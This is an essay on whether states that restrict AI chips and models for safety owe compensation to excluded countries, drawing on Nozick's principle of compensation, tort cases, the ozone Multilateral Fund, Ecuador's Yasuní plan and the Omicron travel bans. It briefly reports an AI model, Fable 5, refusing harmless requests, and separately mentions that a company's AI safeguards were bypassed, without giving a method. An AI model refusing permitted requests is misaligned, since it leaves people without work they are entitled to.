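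Judging each duty separately would be more sensible than putting China in one category for all of them. China could owe the same safety tests as the United States, because its companies build the same kind of system, and still pay less towards a fund because its people have lower incomes. The International Court of Justice's view that a state's status can change supports this approach, though Judge Xue's objection suggests that China might resist it. In September 2025 China said it would stop seeking new special treatment in negotiations at the World Trade Organization, but it kept its developing-country status.

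### Equal limits with unequal support

Climate policy gives poorer countries more time to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits on their emissions, and the Paris Agreement allows those emissions to peak later. For most of these countries, the extra emissions cause little warming. A country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for an additional twenty years adds 2 billion tonnes, which warms the planet by about a thousandth of a degree.

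Such an allowance may not be possible for AI safety restrictions. If a model can help someone design a pandemic, an unprotected copy of its weights is about as dangerous in Kinshasa as in California, and thieves need to steal only one copy. The World Internet Conference calls this a "barrel effect", because a gap in one country's rules can create a danger for every country, just as a barrel's shortest stave limits how much water it holds. On this reasoning, Brazil can't have ten years of weaker safety rules for frontier models on the grounds that the United States had them first.

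The argument applies only to the weights of a dangerous model and the compute needed to train one. A hospital's two hundred chips are far too few for frontier training, so limits on small orders can still be looser for poor countries. The argument also counts against exempting the restricting state's own companies. If poverty doesn't justify an exemption from a safety rule, neither does wealth or friendly relations, unless a country's developers really are easier to supervise. An American company's safeguards can be bypassed too, as happened with Fable in June 2026.

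Even where limits have to be the same for every country, support can differ, and it probably has to be more generous than in climate policy. The freedom to keep emitting was worth a great deal to developing countries and was part of what they received for joining the climate treaties. A uniform AI restriction offers no such freedom, so a negotiator for M could fairly ask for the equivalent in money or in access to safe services. The ozone treaty, covered in a later section, used a fund to help poorer countries give up harmful chemicals altogether.

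In the earlier example, M's chip tracking allowed a milder rule and cut the total cost to $450 million a year. At the equal weights used above, the restricting state would pay $270 million, the second AI power $90 million, and the other rich states together $90 million. All of them would pay less than half of what they would have owed under the stricter rule, so they have a good reason to fund M's inspectors.

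M could also borrow the condition in Article 4.7 and carry out the extra checks only if the money arrives. That is reasonable for a service that M provides mainly for others. Attaching the same condition to M's duty to guard dangerous weights would be reckless, because a theft could kill people in M as well as in the countries that failed to pay.

The record on climate finance suggests M should ask for payment in advance. In 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing ones by 2020. They first passed that sum in 2022, two years late, according to an early draft of the failed COP31 agreement, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). A later UNFCCC draft put the costed needs in developing countries' climate plans at $455 billion to $584 billion a year.

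## What a state owes to those it restricts for the safety of others

Climate negotiators never agreed whether a country that protects itself at other countries' expense has a duty to cover their losses. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defends a duty of this kind between individuals. His argument starts from the fact that some people have limited what others may do in order to make themselves safer. Because he thought governments had no right to tax some people to help others, his argument doesn't depend on Country M being poor or on any belief in equality.

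### The driver with epilepsy

Nozick considers a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. Any one of them might drive for a lifetime without hurting anybody, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would. Nozick asks why these harmless drivers should bear the full burden of other people's ignorance. Losing the right to drive is a serious disadvantage in a society built around the car, but money can make up for much of it, for example by paying for taxis. He concludes that the people whom the ban makes safer should pay this compensation.

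Under Nozick's *principle of compensation*, people who forbid others to do something that "only might harm others" must compensate them for the disadvantage this causes. The principle doesn't cover every ban. Someone who stops a stranger from playing Russian roulette on him owes the stranger nothing. The neighbours of a factory also owe its owner nothing for stopping a profitable but dangerous process, as long as he can earn a living in some other way. A ban on driving does call for compensation, because almost everyone drives and few can easily live without it.

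For excluded countries, the argument runs as follows:

1. Businesses, hospitals and universities around the world ordinarily buy or rent AI chips and use AI models.
2. A buyer in M only might cause harm by doing so, and most buyers never would.
3. The restricting state stops these buyers in order to make its own people and others safer.
4. This leaves people in M at a disadvantage.
5. Those who stop others from doing ordinary things that only might cause harm, in order to be safer, must compensate them for the disadvantage.
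6. The restricting state must therefore compensate people in M.

The first premise is true of a hospital buying two hundred chips but not of training a frontier model, which very few companies do. Whether it holds depends largely on how one describes the purchase. Nozick admits that Russian roulette is also a way of "having fun", and a large data centre in Johor is both an ordinary business and a possible source of computing power for a weapons laboratory. The second premise is false if the restricting state has good evidence against the buyer. The third is only partly true if the state also wants to protect its companies' lead, but this commercial motive hardly weakens M's claim.

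Nozick argues that a state may have the right to forbid something only if it pays the people affected. He is replying to the objection that a state either has the right to impose a ban, and so owes nothing, or has no such right and should lift the ban.

A state could also let everyone buy chips and make buyers pay afterwards for any damage they cause. But Nozick argues that this isn't enough for harms that no payment can make good, or that people would dread even if they were sure of being compensated. An engineered pandemic is such a harm, because no buyer could afford the damages and the many people it killed could not be compensated.

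### Three ways to measure the payment

The philosopher Toby Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, sets out three amounts that Nozick's argument uses.

*Market compensation* is the price the two sides would have agreed on if the restricting state had had to buy M's consent. The state values the added safety at $5 billion a year, and the restriction costs M $1 billion, so both could accept any price in between, such as the midpoint of $3 billion. Nozick thinks no theory can determine where in that range a fair price lies, and that bargaining is the only reliable way to find out. Handfield infers that where this measure applies, there is a strong presumption against imposing the restriction first and paying later.

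*Full compensation* is the least that would leave M no worse off. That is $1 billion, or $800 million after deducting the $200 million the added safety is worth to M. Nozick's definition favours the deduction, since it compares a person's whole situation with and without the ban. But the deduction takes M's whole gain from protection it never requested, whereas sharing the cost in proportion to benefit would take only $38 million. The deduction is also hard to reconcile with Nozick's view that people may not throw books into a stranger's house and demand payment.

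The smallest payment covers only M's *disadvantage* compared with similar countries. Suppose M's data centres would have put it $400 million a year ahead of them. The restriction costs M $1 billion, so M ends up $600 million behind, and a payment of that amount makes it level. M's safety gain doesn't change the payment if the similar countries are just as well protected.

The table gives the results in millions of dollars a year, leaving out the extra sales of the restricting state's firms.

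| Measure | Payment to M | M's balance, including safety | Restricting state's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, at the halfway price | 3,000 | +2,200 | +2,000 |
| Full, without the deduction | 1,000 | +200 | +4,000 |
| Full, with the deduction | 800 | 0 | +4,200 |
| Disadvantage only | 600 | −200 | +4,400 |

Nozick chooses between the measures by asking what the people imposing the ban get from those they restrict. A shop's customers are better off because the shop exists, so they should pay the market price. The people protected by a driving ban get only relief from a danger that the driver would have posed. They would be just as safe if he had never existed, so Nozick thinks they need to compensate him only for his disadvantage.

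Full compensation for M, perhaps less a modest contribution for its own safety, is easier to defend than the $600 million it would get if it were treated like the driver with epilepsy. M seems to be in the driver's position, because smugglers could not divert chips through M if M didn't exist. But the restricting state's developers helped make advanced chips dangerous by building powerful models with them, whereas other road users did nothing to make epilepsy dangerous. A state that helped create a danger has a weak claim to use the cheapest measure of compensation.

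M can fairly sell some of what it provides at a profit, as a shop sells goods. If M tracks chips for the restricting state, it supplies a service that the state would not have without M, and it may charge more than the $50 million that the tracking costs.

### Owing money for doing the right thing

People can act rightly and still owe compensation, so a state may owe it for a restriction even if imposing the restriction was not wrong. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagines a hiker caught in a mountain blizzard who breaks a window to get into a locked cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Few people would blame the hiker, but almost everyone would expect the hiker to pay for the damage. Feinberg explains this with the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between *infringing* a right,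 which means acting against it, and *violating* it, which means doing so wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's property right but does not violate it.

The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910) is a real case of the same kind. In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope that wore through. The waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay for the damage because the crew had saved the ship by keeping it where it damaged the dock.

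Two judges dissented because they thought that someone who builds a dock and agrees to let ships moor there accepts the risk of storms. One could say the same about investors who built data centres in Malaysia after the United States began restricting chips in 2022. But those investors had less reason to expect a limit on renting out computing, which American officials had said was not an export.

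The majority also set aside cases in which the claimant's own property was the source of the danger. This makes the comparison with M less exact, because chips in M could end up in a weapons laboratory, while a dock threatens nobody. A closer comparison is another of Thomson's examples, discussed by Feinberg, in which an attacker ties a child to the front of a tank and his intended victim can survive only by blowing up the tank. The victim owes nothing to the attacker's heirs but has a strong obligation to the child's parents. Smugglers similarly hide among ordinary buyers. A state that stops all sales to stop the smugglers owes the smugglers nothing, but it may owe something to the ordinary buyers.

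In *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co* (1972), the Arizona Supreme Court permanently closed a cattle feedlot after a developer, Del Webb, sued. Webb had to pay a reasonable part of the cost of moving the feedlot or shutting it down, according to ELR's summary of the decision, *Spur Indus., Inc. v. Del E. Webb Dev. Co* (1972). The feedlot dated from the mid-1950s, and Webb began building Sun City, a retirement town, nearby in 1959. Both grew until flies and smells from up to 30,000 cattle were reaching the houses.

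News-Sun's *Court picks defendants* (1973) and other local press reports from those years describe the dispute and the judges' reasons. Spur had to move to protect the public, not because it had done anything wrong. Webb had taken advantage of cheap rural land and brought residents close enough to smell the feedlot. If a city had simply grown out towards the feedlot, Spur would have had to bear the cost itself. The judges left a lower court to decide the amount Webb owed. Spur's lawyer had said the company could lose nearly $2 million.

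The restricting state resembles Webb if its developers created the danger after M's data centres were already running. An owner who built after the danger and the controls were well known has a weaker claim, because that owner is the newcomer. Spur's cattle were actually bothering people, whereas most data centres in M harm nobody, so if Spur deserved payment, an operator who only might cause harm has at least as good a claim. Spur's case also suggests a modest payment, covering the costs of moving or closing, such as cancelled contracts and refitted buildings, but not fifteen years of lost profits.

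### Does anyone have a right to buy chips?

Feinberg says there can hardly be a duty to compensate someone whose rights were not infringed, though they might deserve sympathy or charity. The cabin, the dock and the feedlot all belonged to someone, but a company in M that merely hoped to buy chips seems to have lost nothing it had a right to.

Nozick could answer that people have a right to make contracts with anyone who is willing. On this view, states owe compensation for the sales they forbid, but firms owe nothing merely for refusing to sell.

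Many people reject such a broad right to trade. Governments ban dangerous goods without compensating the buyers, and hardly anyone objects. But a ban on a government's own citizens usually protects them too, applies equally to their neighbours, and comes from lawmakers they can vote out. Nozick discusses a similar idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, such as those of driving, because each gains the same freedom. M has no such bargain with the restricting state. That state's developers expose people in M to the risks of frontier models, while companies in M may not buy the chips they would need to impose similar risks in return.

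Under this answer, M has grounds to complain about one-sided rules, but no right to chips. The restricting state could address that complaint by limiting its own developers instead of paying.

### Threats made for money

If countries receive money for going without dangerous technology, a government might announce a frontier AI programme just to sell its cancellation. Nozick calls this an *unproductive exchange*. A neighbour who really wants to build something ugly can fairly ask for money not to. But if he draws up the plan only to sell his promise not to build, the buyer gets only relief from a threat that the prospect of payment created. Nozick says the same of blackmail and protection rackets. Handfield concludes that someone who makes a threat only to profit from dropping it should get nothing.

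Nozick also suggests how much to charge when the plan is genuine. In his example, a writer discovers a secret that would help sell a book. He may ask the person concerned for the royalties he would lose by leaving the secret out, but not for the most that person would pay for his silence. Similarly, M could claim what it would have earned from the chips if nobody had offered compensation. The best evidence would be budgets, signed orders and grid connections that predate the offer.

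A country that sincerely wants to build a dangerous system isn't blackmailing anyone by asking for compensation. It resembles the factory owner with the dangerous process, who gets no compensation if he has other ways to earn a living. Most excluded countries, however, would be asking to be compensated for losing hospital scans, cloud services and research that a rule against dangerous uses also happened to stop.

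### Disadvantaged compared with whom?

Nozick has no theory of what counts as a disadvantage and admits that he leaves his principle in a "somewhat fuzzy state". In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, Rabinowitz (1978) points out that Nozick compares people with a "normal situation" he never defines. If "normal" means the average in a society, the comparison changes whenever many rich or poor people move in.

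The same gap could cost M a great deal. M is $600 million behind similar countries that have free access to chips. But if those countries face the same restriction and lose as much as M does, M is still $400 million ahead of them and gets nothing. The restricting state could therefore reduce what it owes M by restricting those countries too.

Rabinowitz also asks what happens to people who were already below the normal situation. If M would have been $300 million behind similar countries anyway, the restriction leaves it $1.3 billion behind. Nozick doesn't say whether the restricting state should pay the whole amount. The state could reasonably pay only the $1 billion that the restriction took away and treat the rest as a matter for development aid.

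Rich people can lose heavily under Nozick's principle and receive nothing. Rabinowitz imagines poor families who move next to a dangerous factory and make its owner close it. The owner has other ways to earn a living, so the families owe him nothing, even though he was there first. By contrast, the Arizona judges made Webb pay partly because Spur was there first. Under Nozick's principle, a Singaporean cloud company could also lose most of its business and have no claim, because Singapore would still be rich.

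Rabinowitz thinks Nozick's whole approach is radically mistaken. He would have a community adopt public rules on risk and use democratic procedures to decide who writes them. No such procedures exist between countries for AI. But his criticisms are still a good reason to prefer full compensation, which requires estimating M's loss but not deciding what is normal for a country.

Nozick's standard also ignores unusual preferences. As Handfield notes, someone who loves hunting down criminals gets no extra compensation when a state takes over the job. Likewise, M's government could not claim extra for feeling humiliated at having no national supercomputer. Handfield tentatively suggests that a standard sum is fair where money can easily replace what people have lost. Money can easily replace rental income from a data centre, but not the health of a patient whose cancer a hospital missed because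 it had lost its diagnostic model.

### States as debtors, and small orders

Drivers and hikers are people, but M and the restricting state are not. Nozick denied that a society has a good of its own, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his line that there are "only individual people". His view still allows payments between states. He thinks an association can have the rights its members transfer to it, so a government could collect what its people are owed. But he would not let a gain for some people in M cancel a loss for others. If a rule made M's richest data-centre owner $100 million richer and cost M's hospitals $100 million, the hospitals would still have a claim.

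Nozick has more trouble with dangers that arise only when many small acts add up. Rabinowitz imagines a group of factories that together frighten everyone living nearby, although no single factory is dangerous enough to justify closing it. The neighbours can make one owner of all the factories reduce the risk, but not if he sells each factory to a different buyer, even though the danger is the same.

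Sixty unrelated universities that each buy two hundred H100s pose the same problem. None could train a frontier model with its own chips, but smugglers who collected the chips from all sixty would have 12,000. A state might reasonably restrict all of the universities. Like the harmless driver, each would then be restricted because of a danger to which it adds almost nothing, and this strengthens its claim to compensation.

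### When the restricting state can't or won't pay

Nozick sees the cost of compensation as a useful test of a ban. If the security a ban gives some people is worth less than what it takes from others, those who want the ban will be unable or unwilling to pay, and it will lapse, as it should. The restriction on M easily passes this test, since the restricting state gains $5 billion.

The test can fail if most of the safety goes to other countries. Suppose a restriction costs M $1 billion and provides safety worth $600 million to the restricting state, $200 million to M and $4.4 billion to other countries. The total benefit is more than five times the cost, but if the restricting state had to pay M the full $1 billion itself, it would lose $400 million and might drop the restriction. The other countries would need to contribute.

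A poor state may be unable to pay even for a restriction it badly needs. In a passage Rabinowitz quotes, Nozick allows a poor community to restrain dangerous people without fully compensating them, as long as it gives up enough to leave its members no better off than the people they restrain. This would not excuse the United States, because $1 billion a year divided among its 350 million people is less than $3 each.

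A restricting state is more likely to be unwilling to pay compensation than unable to. Under Nozick's principle, a state that won't pay has no right to restrict. That rule would be dangerous if voting down the compensation budget meant releasing chips that could help someone cause a pandemic. The cabin case supports a safer rule, that the state may still restrict but owes compensation. A hiker with no money may still break in, and then owes the owner. The Minnesota Supreme Court likewise noted that a starving man may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can.

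If compensation is left until later, the restricting state already has the protection it wanted and so has little reason to pay, and M has no court that can force it to. For a planned rule, such as a new licence requirement, the restricting state could set the money aside before the rule took effect. Payment afterwards would then be reserved for emergencies.

### Who should receive the money

M's $1 billion is a total of many people's losses. One possible breakdown, in millions of dollars a year, is as follows.

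| Who in M bears the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hospitals, businesses and other users who pay more or go without | 400 |
| Local owners of data centres | 300 |
| Workers who earn less | 200 |
| The government, through lost taxes and extra inspections | 100 |

Paying M's government would be simplest, but the government bears only a tenth of the loss and might spend the rest of the money on something unrelated. Firms can prove their losses most easily because they have contracts and accounts, but if only firms were paid, data centre owners would receive $300 million while patients and technicians got nothing. Foreign owners would also need to claim separately, since their lost profits are not part of M's loss.

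*Individual users* together have the largest claim, but each has the least reason to pursue it. Spread over 50 million people, $400 million a year is $8 each. Nozick describes the same problem with pollution. If a polluter costs every American twenty cents, nobody will sue, although the total is large. He suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of everyone affected and distribute the money.

An independent fund could do this for M's users. It would do more good by paying for the computing their hospitals have lost than by sending out cheques for $8. Firms with documented losses could apply to it directly, and the government could recover the cost of its inspections. The fund would need to publish its accounts, and if a government had helped smugglers, the money should bypass that government.

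### If the danger turns out to be smaller

Some restrictions will turn out to have been unnecessary, but the restricting state still isn't entitled to a refund of the compensation it paid. That compensation is for the restriction itself. A driver banned from the road for the safety of others is owed compensation for the ban even if he would never have caused an accident, and a hiker who breaks a cabin window to shelter from a storm still owes the owner for it if the storm clears an hour later.

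The discovery may, however, change what M should contribute for its own safety. Suppose the restricting state has paid M $800 million a year for three years, after deducting $200 million a year for M's safety gain. If the danger was real but nothing happened, the deduction was fair, just as an insurer keeps the premium after a year without a fire. If the restriction never reduced any danger, M got nothing for those deductions, and the restricting state should pay M another $600 million.

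Officials shouldn't have to be right every time. In the Duluth case, a witness who had not been there during the storm said the crew could have moved the ship to a more sheltered berth or, at worst, let it run aground on soft mud. The Minnesota Supreme Court required only ordinary care, not "the highest human intelligence". By that standard, officials who restricted chips on reasonable evidence did nothing wrong, and their government owes the ordinary compensation.

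If officials ignored good evidence or invented the danger, they violated people's rights, in Thomson's sense, as well as infringing them. Their government should then lift the restriction and compensate for losses that yearly payments miss, such as those of a company that went bankrupt while waiting for a licence. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models may fall in between. Whether the officials were careless depends on whether they could have learned beforehand what Anthropic's later tests suggested, that weaker models could find the same flaws.

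A state that had to compensate others only for mistaken restrictions would have a strong reason never to admit a mistake. If it has to pay from the first day of any restriction, justified or not, it can stop paying by admitting the mistake and lifting the restriction.

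## How earlier schemes paid, or failed to pay, for the costs of protection

Governments have rarely paid other countries for losses caused by protective rules. The main exception is the treaty protecting the ozone layer, under which rich countries have spent almost $4 billion helping poorer ones give up harmful chemicals. Ecuador got almost nothing when it offered to leave oil in the ground, and South Africa got nothing when other countries closed their borders after it warned them about a new virus variant.

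### The Multilateral Fund

Factories once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs drift upwards and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC use. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but they would still have to replace equipment, even though rich countries had used most of the CFCs.

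In 1990 governments therefore agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the treaty's text on finance, requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of complying. An incremental cost is the extra cost of doing a job without the banned chemical. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII* lists the costs that count, including patents, new machinery, retraining, more expensive raw materials and early factory closures. The fund takes any savings into account and pays higher running costs only for a transition period.

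One example is a 1995 funding request for Batimetal's factory at Beni Mansour, Algeria, which used 110 tonnes of CFC-11 a year to make foam-filled steel building panels. The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, proposed replacing the CFC-11 with pentane, which doesn't harm ozone but catches fire easily. UNIDO's *Preparation of investment project for the phase out of CFC 11* (1995) sets out the costs.

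| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pentane tank, pumps, safety equipment, trials and training | $650,000 |
| Allowance for unforeseen expenses, 10% | $65,000 |
| Two years of dearer foam | $850,000 |
| UNIDO's overheads, 13% | $203,450 |
| Total requested | $1,768,450 |

The baseline was the factory's 1994 production with CFC-11. Foam cost $1.95 a kilogram with CFC-11 and would cost $2.45 with pentane. Pentane foam is also about 10 per cent denser, so the same panels would need 726,000 kilograms of it instead of 660,000. The extra cost per year was therefore

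726,000 × $2.45 − 660,000 × $1.95 = $491,700.

UNIDO counted two years of this and discounted future costs at 10 per cent a year, which gives 491,700/1.1 + 491,700/1.1², or about $850,000.

This was less than full compensation. The equipment would last ten years, and if pentane foam stayed as expensive throughout, the extra cost would have a present value of about $3 million at the same discount rate. Batimetal would have had to absorb more than $2 million of that or pass it on to its customers, and it also had to pay for the building work. The time limit kept the fund's costs down and gave factories a reason to look for cheaper methods.

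The sum also depends on the substitute. UNIDO judged another chemical, HCFC-141b, the most acceptable on technical and economic grounds, but HCFC-141b still does about a tenth as much damage to ozone as CFC-11, and Batimetal didn't want a temporary solution. Many other factories chose such chemicals and later had to convert again, and the fund is still helping to pay for these second conversions.

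Rich countries pay into the fund according to the UN's scale of assessments, which is based mainly on national income. Their contributions must come on top of other aid. Recipients share control of the money, because a contested decision needs a majority of the developing countries as well as a majority of the others.

Governments pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund between 1991 and 2025, of which it had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It has approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, which have ended the production and use of about 510,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. The payments work out at less than $8 a kilogram, including money spent on administration and on gases that warm the climate without harming ozone. By UNIDO's method, the Algerian conversion would have cost $5.53 a kilogram.

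Even this fund has trouble raising money. Its budget for 2021 to 2023 was $540 million (IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*). The next budget was the largest ever, at just under $1 billion (IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges*). For 2027 to 2029, the treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion (allAfrica's *Rwanda*, 2026). In November 2026 governments settled on $695 million, 57 per cent of the lower estimate. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but only $360 million of it is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier budgets.

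### Why rich countries agreed to pay

Rich countries could not protect the ozone layer alone. India and China refused to join the Montreal Protocol without financial help, and both expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators, which then used CFCs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American law professor Cass Sunstein reproduces official US estimates from the 1980s. The estimates put the benefit to Americans at about $1.4 trillion if the United States cut its use of CFCs alone, and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in. The estimated cost to Americans was $21 billion either way.

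Other countries' cooperation was therefore worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States. The fund's first three-year budget was only $160 million, with another $80 million to be added if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Besides offering money, the Montreal Protocol put pressure on developing countries to join, because its members agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. Chemical companies in rich countries also had substitutes to sell. The American government at first opposed the fund because it feared having to pay for climate change in the same way. Under the treaty's finance article, the fund sets no precedent for other environmental problems.

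### Ecuador's oil

Under the Yasuní-ITT plan, Ecuador offered not to drill for oil in the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini fields under Yasuní National Park. The government estimated that drilling there would earn the state about $7.2 billion. It asked foreigners to contribute half of that, $3.6 billion, and Ecuador would bear the other half itself. The plan would have kept about 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, and foreigners would have paid about $9 a tonne. Large contributors would receive certificates entitling them to a refund if Ecuador drilled after all.

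President Rafael Correa ended the plan in August 2013 and blamed the rest of the world. Donors had pledged about $116 million, but the fund held only $13 million, or 0.4 per cent of the sum Ecuador wanted.

Potential donors had little to lose by waiting for others to pay. The avoided emissions equaled about four days of the world's fossil emissions, and other oil producers could have supplied Ecuador's customers. Germany had shown early interest, but its development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to pay into the fund, partly because other oil producers might then have asked for money too.

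The baseline was also a problem, because Ecuador was giving up $7.2 billion only if it would otherwise have drilled. Correa had to keep a drilling plan ready to make the loss believable, but the plan made donors doubt that he would keep his promise. Any country that asks for money to give up a frontier AI programme would have the same trouble, since convincing plans to build would make others trust it less to stop.

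The size of the loss also changed over time. Oil cost about $110 a barrel when Correa gave up on the scheme and less than $30 in January 2016. Ecuador began pumping from the fields later that year. Campaigners had been trying to force a referendum since 2013. When it was held in August 2023, about 59 per cent of voters chose to leave the remaining oil in the ground. The state oil company estimated that this would cost $13.8 billion over twenty years, nearly twice the original estimate.

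The voters thus accepted the whole cost, after foreigners had refused to pay half of it. But most voters in Orellana, the province that contains much of the park, wanted the drilling to continue, probably because many jobs there depend on it. The Constitutional Court had given the government one year to shut the field down. A year later, it had closed one of more than 240 wells and said it needed until 2029 to close the rest.

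### The Omicron travel bans

South Africa reported a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, later named Omicron, to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November 2021. Within days Britain, the European Union, the United States and many others had restricted travel from southern Africa. The variant was already spreading elsewhere, and Dutch scientists found it in local samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the bans began.

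The Southern African Tourism Services Association surveyed more than 600 businesses and estimated that customers had cancelled bookings worth about 1 billion rand, or roughly $60 million, within 48 hours. The World Travel and Tourism Council had calculated that an earlier British restriction cost South Africa about 26 million rand a day. At that rate, the new nineteen-day British ban would have cost about 500 million rand. Both organisations represent the travel industry and had a reason to choose high figures.

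Neither figure isolates the effect of the bans. Some tourists would have stayed away anyway once they heard about the variant, and some who cancelled may have come later. A fair estimate would require comparing South Africa's bookings with those of a country that had as much Omicron but faced no ban, and few such countries were left by mid-December.

Nobody compensated South Africa for the travel bans. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on outbreaks, governments had to avoid needless restrictions and explain those they imposed, but they did not have to pay for the damage. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans punished the country for its skill at detecting variants. The bans also disrupted flights carrying the chemicals its laboratories needed to keep tracking the virus.

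The WHO warned that such bans could discourage countries from reporting what they find. This didn't happen in South Africa, whose scientists reported two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5, a few months later. But those scientists belonged to an unusually strong and open research network, and other governments may react differently. If a government delays a report or tests less, outsiders may never find out.

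Malaysia faces a similar choice as it investigates alleged re-exports of chips. If honest reports lead to tighter limits on every Malaysian buyer, officials have a reason not to investigate thoroughly. A restricting state could encourage accurate reports by promising that a country that reports smuggling will keep its access to chips, or at least will not pay for the extra checks.

### Solar geoengineering and the world that did not happen

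Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It could reduce the damage from global warming in most places but bring drought to some. No government has done it on a large scale, so the proposals for compensating those harmed are untested.

The philosopher Toby Svoboda and the climate scientist Peter Irvine doubt that a just scheme to compensate for harm from geoengineering is feasible soon. In *Ethical and Technical Challenges in Compensating for Harm Due to Solar Radiation Management Geoengineering* (2014), they argue that people disagree about who should pay, which harms count and how much to pay for them. They add that scientists would struggle to tell whether geoengineering had caused a particular drought, because droughts also occur without it.

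Climate scientists approach this problem by comparing probabilities. If *p*₁ is the chance of a drought with geoengineering and *p*₀ the chance without it, then

share of the risk due to geoengineering = 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁.

Suppose the chance of a severe drought in some country is 15 per cent a year with geoengineering and would be 10 per cent without it. One third of the risk is due to geoengineering, so if a drought does $900 million of damage, the country could claim $300 million. But the 10 per cent comes from a computer model of a world nobody can observe. Another model might give 14 per cent, which would reduce the claim to $60 million. If unchecked warming would have raised the chance to 20 per cent, geoengineering made the drought less likely and the country can claim nothing. The country might prefer to compare against the climate before industrialisation, when the chance was perhaps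 5 per cent, and claim $600 million.

Joshua Horton, Andrew Parker and David Keith are more hopeful. In *Liability for Solar Geoengineering* (2015), they point to existing schemes for oil spills and nuclear accidents and argue that courts or commissions could work with probabilities of this kind. In *Multilateral Parametric Climate Risk Insurance* (2019), Horton and Keith proposed parametric insurance, which avoids the question of cause by paying a fixed sum when a measurement, such as rainfall, crosses a threshold the parties chose in advance. Countries that want geoengineering would help to fund this insurance for those that fear it. If they believe geoengineering won't cause droughts, they should expect the insurance to cost them little.

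Such insurance already exists for natural disasters. A Caribbean scheme paid Haiti nearly $8 million about two weeks after the earthquake of January 2010, long before anyone could have added up the damage. But the measurement can miss a real loss. Malawi had drought insurance in 2016, when millions of its people needed food aid, but the insurer's model at first showed too little damage for a payment because farmers had planted a faster-growing maize than the model assumed. The insurer corrected the model and paid about $8 million, months after the harvest failed.

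### What the ozone formula would pay for AI

The Multilateral Fund succeeded where the other schemes didn't partly because the substances it dealt with were easy to define. CFC-11 is the same molecule everywhere, so governments could list it in a treaty. AI chips are almost as easy to define. Governments can list them by total processing performance, although officials have to revise the thresholds as chips improve. Hosted models are harder to list because the owner can change one overnight. A payment for loss of access, for example, would not have covered the harmless requests that Fable 5 refused after its return.

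The formula also needs a substitute that does the same job. Suppose a hospital group in Country M reads scans with a model that costs $2 million a year. A restriction takes this model away, and another that reads the scans equally well costs $2.6 million a year, plus $300,000 for testing and retraining. Counting two years at a 10 per cent discount, as UNIDO did, the incremental cost is

$300,000 + $600,000/1.1 + $600,000/1.1² ≈ $1.34 million.

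A fund could pay that from invoices, without having to estimate what M's economy would have looked like in another world.

Pentane can replace CFC-11 because the gas that makes foam rise doesn't have to be one that destroys ozone. Many losses from AI restrictions can't be made up with a safe substitute, because a frontier model's useful ability and its dangerous one are often the same. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank fix them or help a thief exploit them. A substitute that served the bank equally well would be about as dangerous, and a safer one would miss some flaws. With the safer one, the bank's loss is the damage from break-ins that the better model would have prevented, and proving that loss is as hard as proving that geoengineering caused a drought.

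Chips fall somewhere in between. A university that can't import two hundred H100s can often rent the same computing power from an approved American company, and a fund could cover the higher price. That wouldn't help a local company that wanted to own the data centre. Under the ozone rules, an owner can claim for working capacity that a ban makes idle, so the company would get nothing for a data centre it had only planned. There is also no safe substitute for a country that wants to train its own frontier model.

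Where nobody can prove the loss, a fixed payment in the style of Horton and Keith might work better. The restricting state could promise buyers 1 per cent of the price of their chips for every month a licence takes beyond the third. A company in M that ordered 10,000 chips at $30,000 each and waited nine months would get $18 million. Some buyers would receive more than they had lost and others less. But a state that expects to decide quickly would risk little by making the promise, and it would have a reason to hire enough licensing officers.

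### The size of the bill and the need for cooperation

Pledges to the Multilateral Fund have averaged about $150 million a year. Country M's hypothetical loss of $1 billion a year is nearly seven times that, and M is only one country. Governments have rarely paid such sums for other countries' losses. They might be more willing to pay if the money covered only a two-year transition, as in Algeria, but that is fair only to people who can find a substitute by then. The AI industry could afford more, since M's loss is about a third of one per cent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

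Willingness to pay is likely to be the bigger obstacle. India could make its own CFCs, so the United States needed its consent to keep them out of the air. M can't make advanced chips, so the restricting state can withhold them without M's consent. M's bargaining position is therefore weaker than India's and closer to that of South Africa, which had already given its warning when other countries closed their borders to it.

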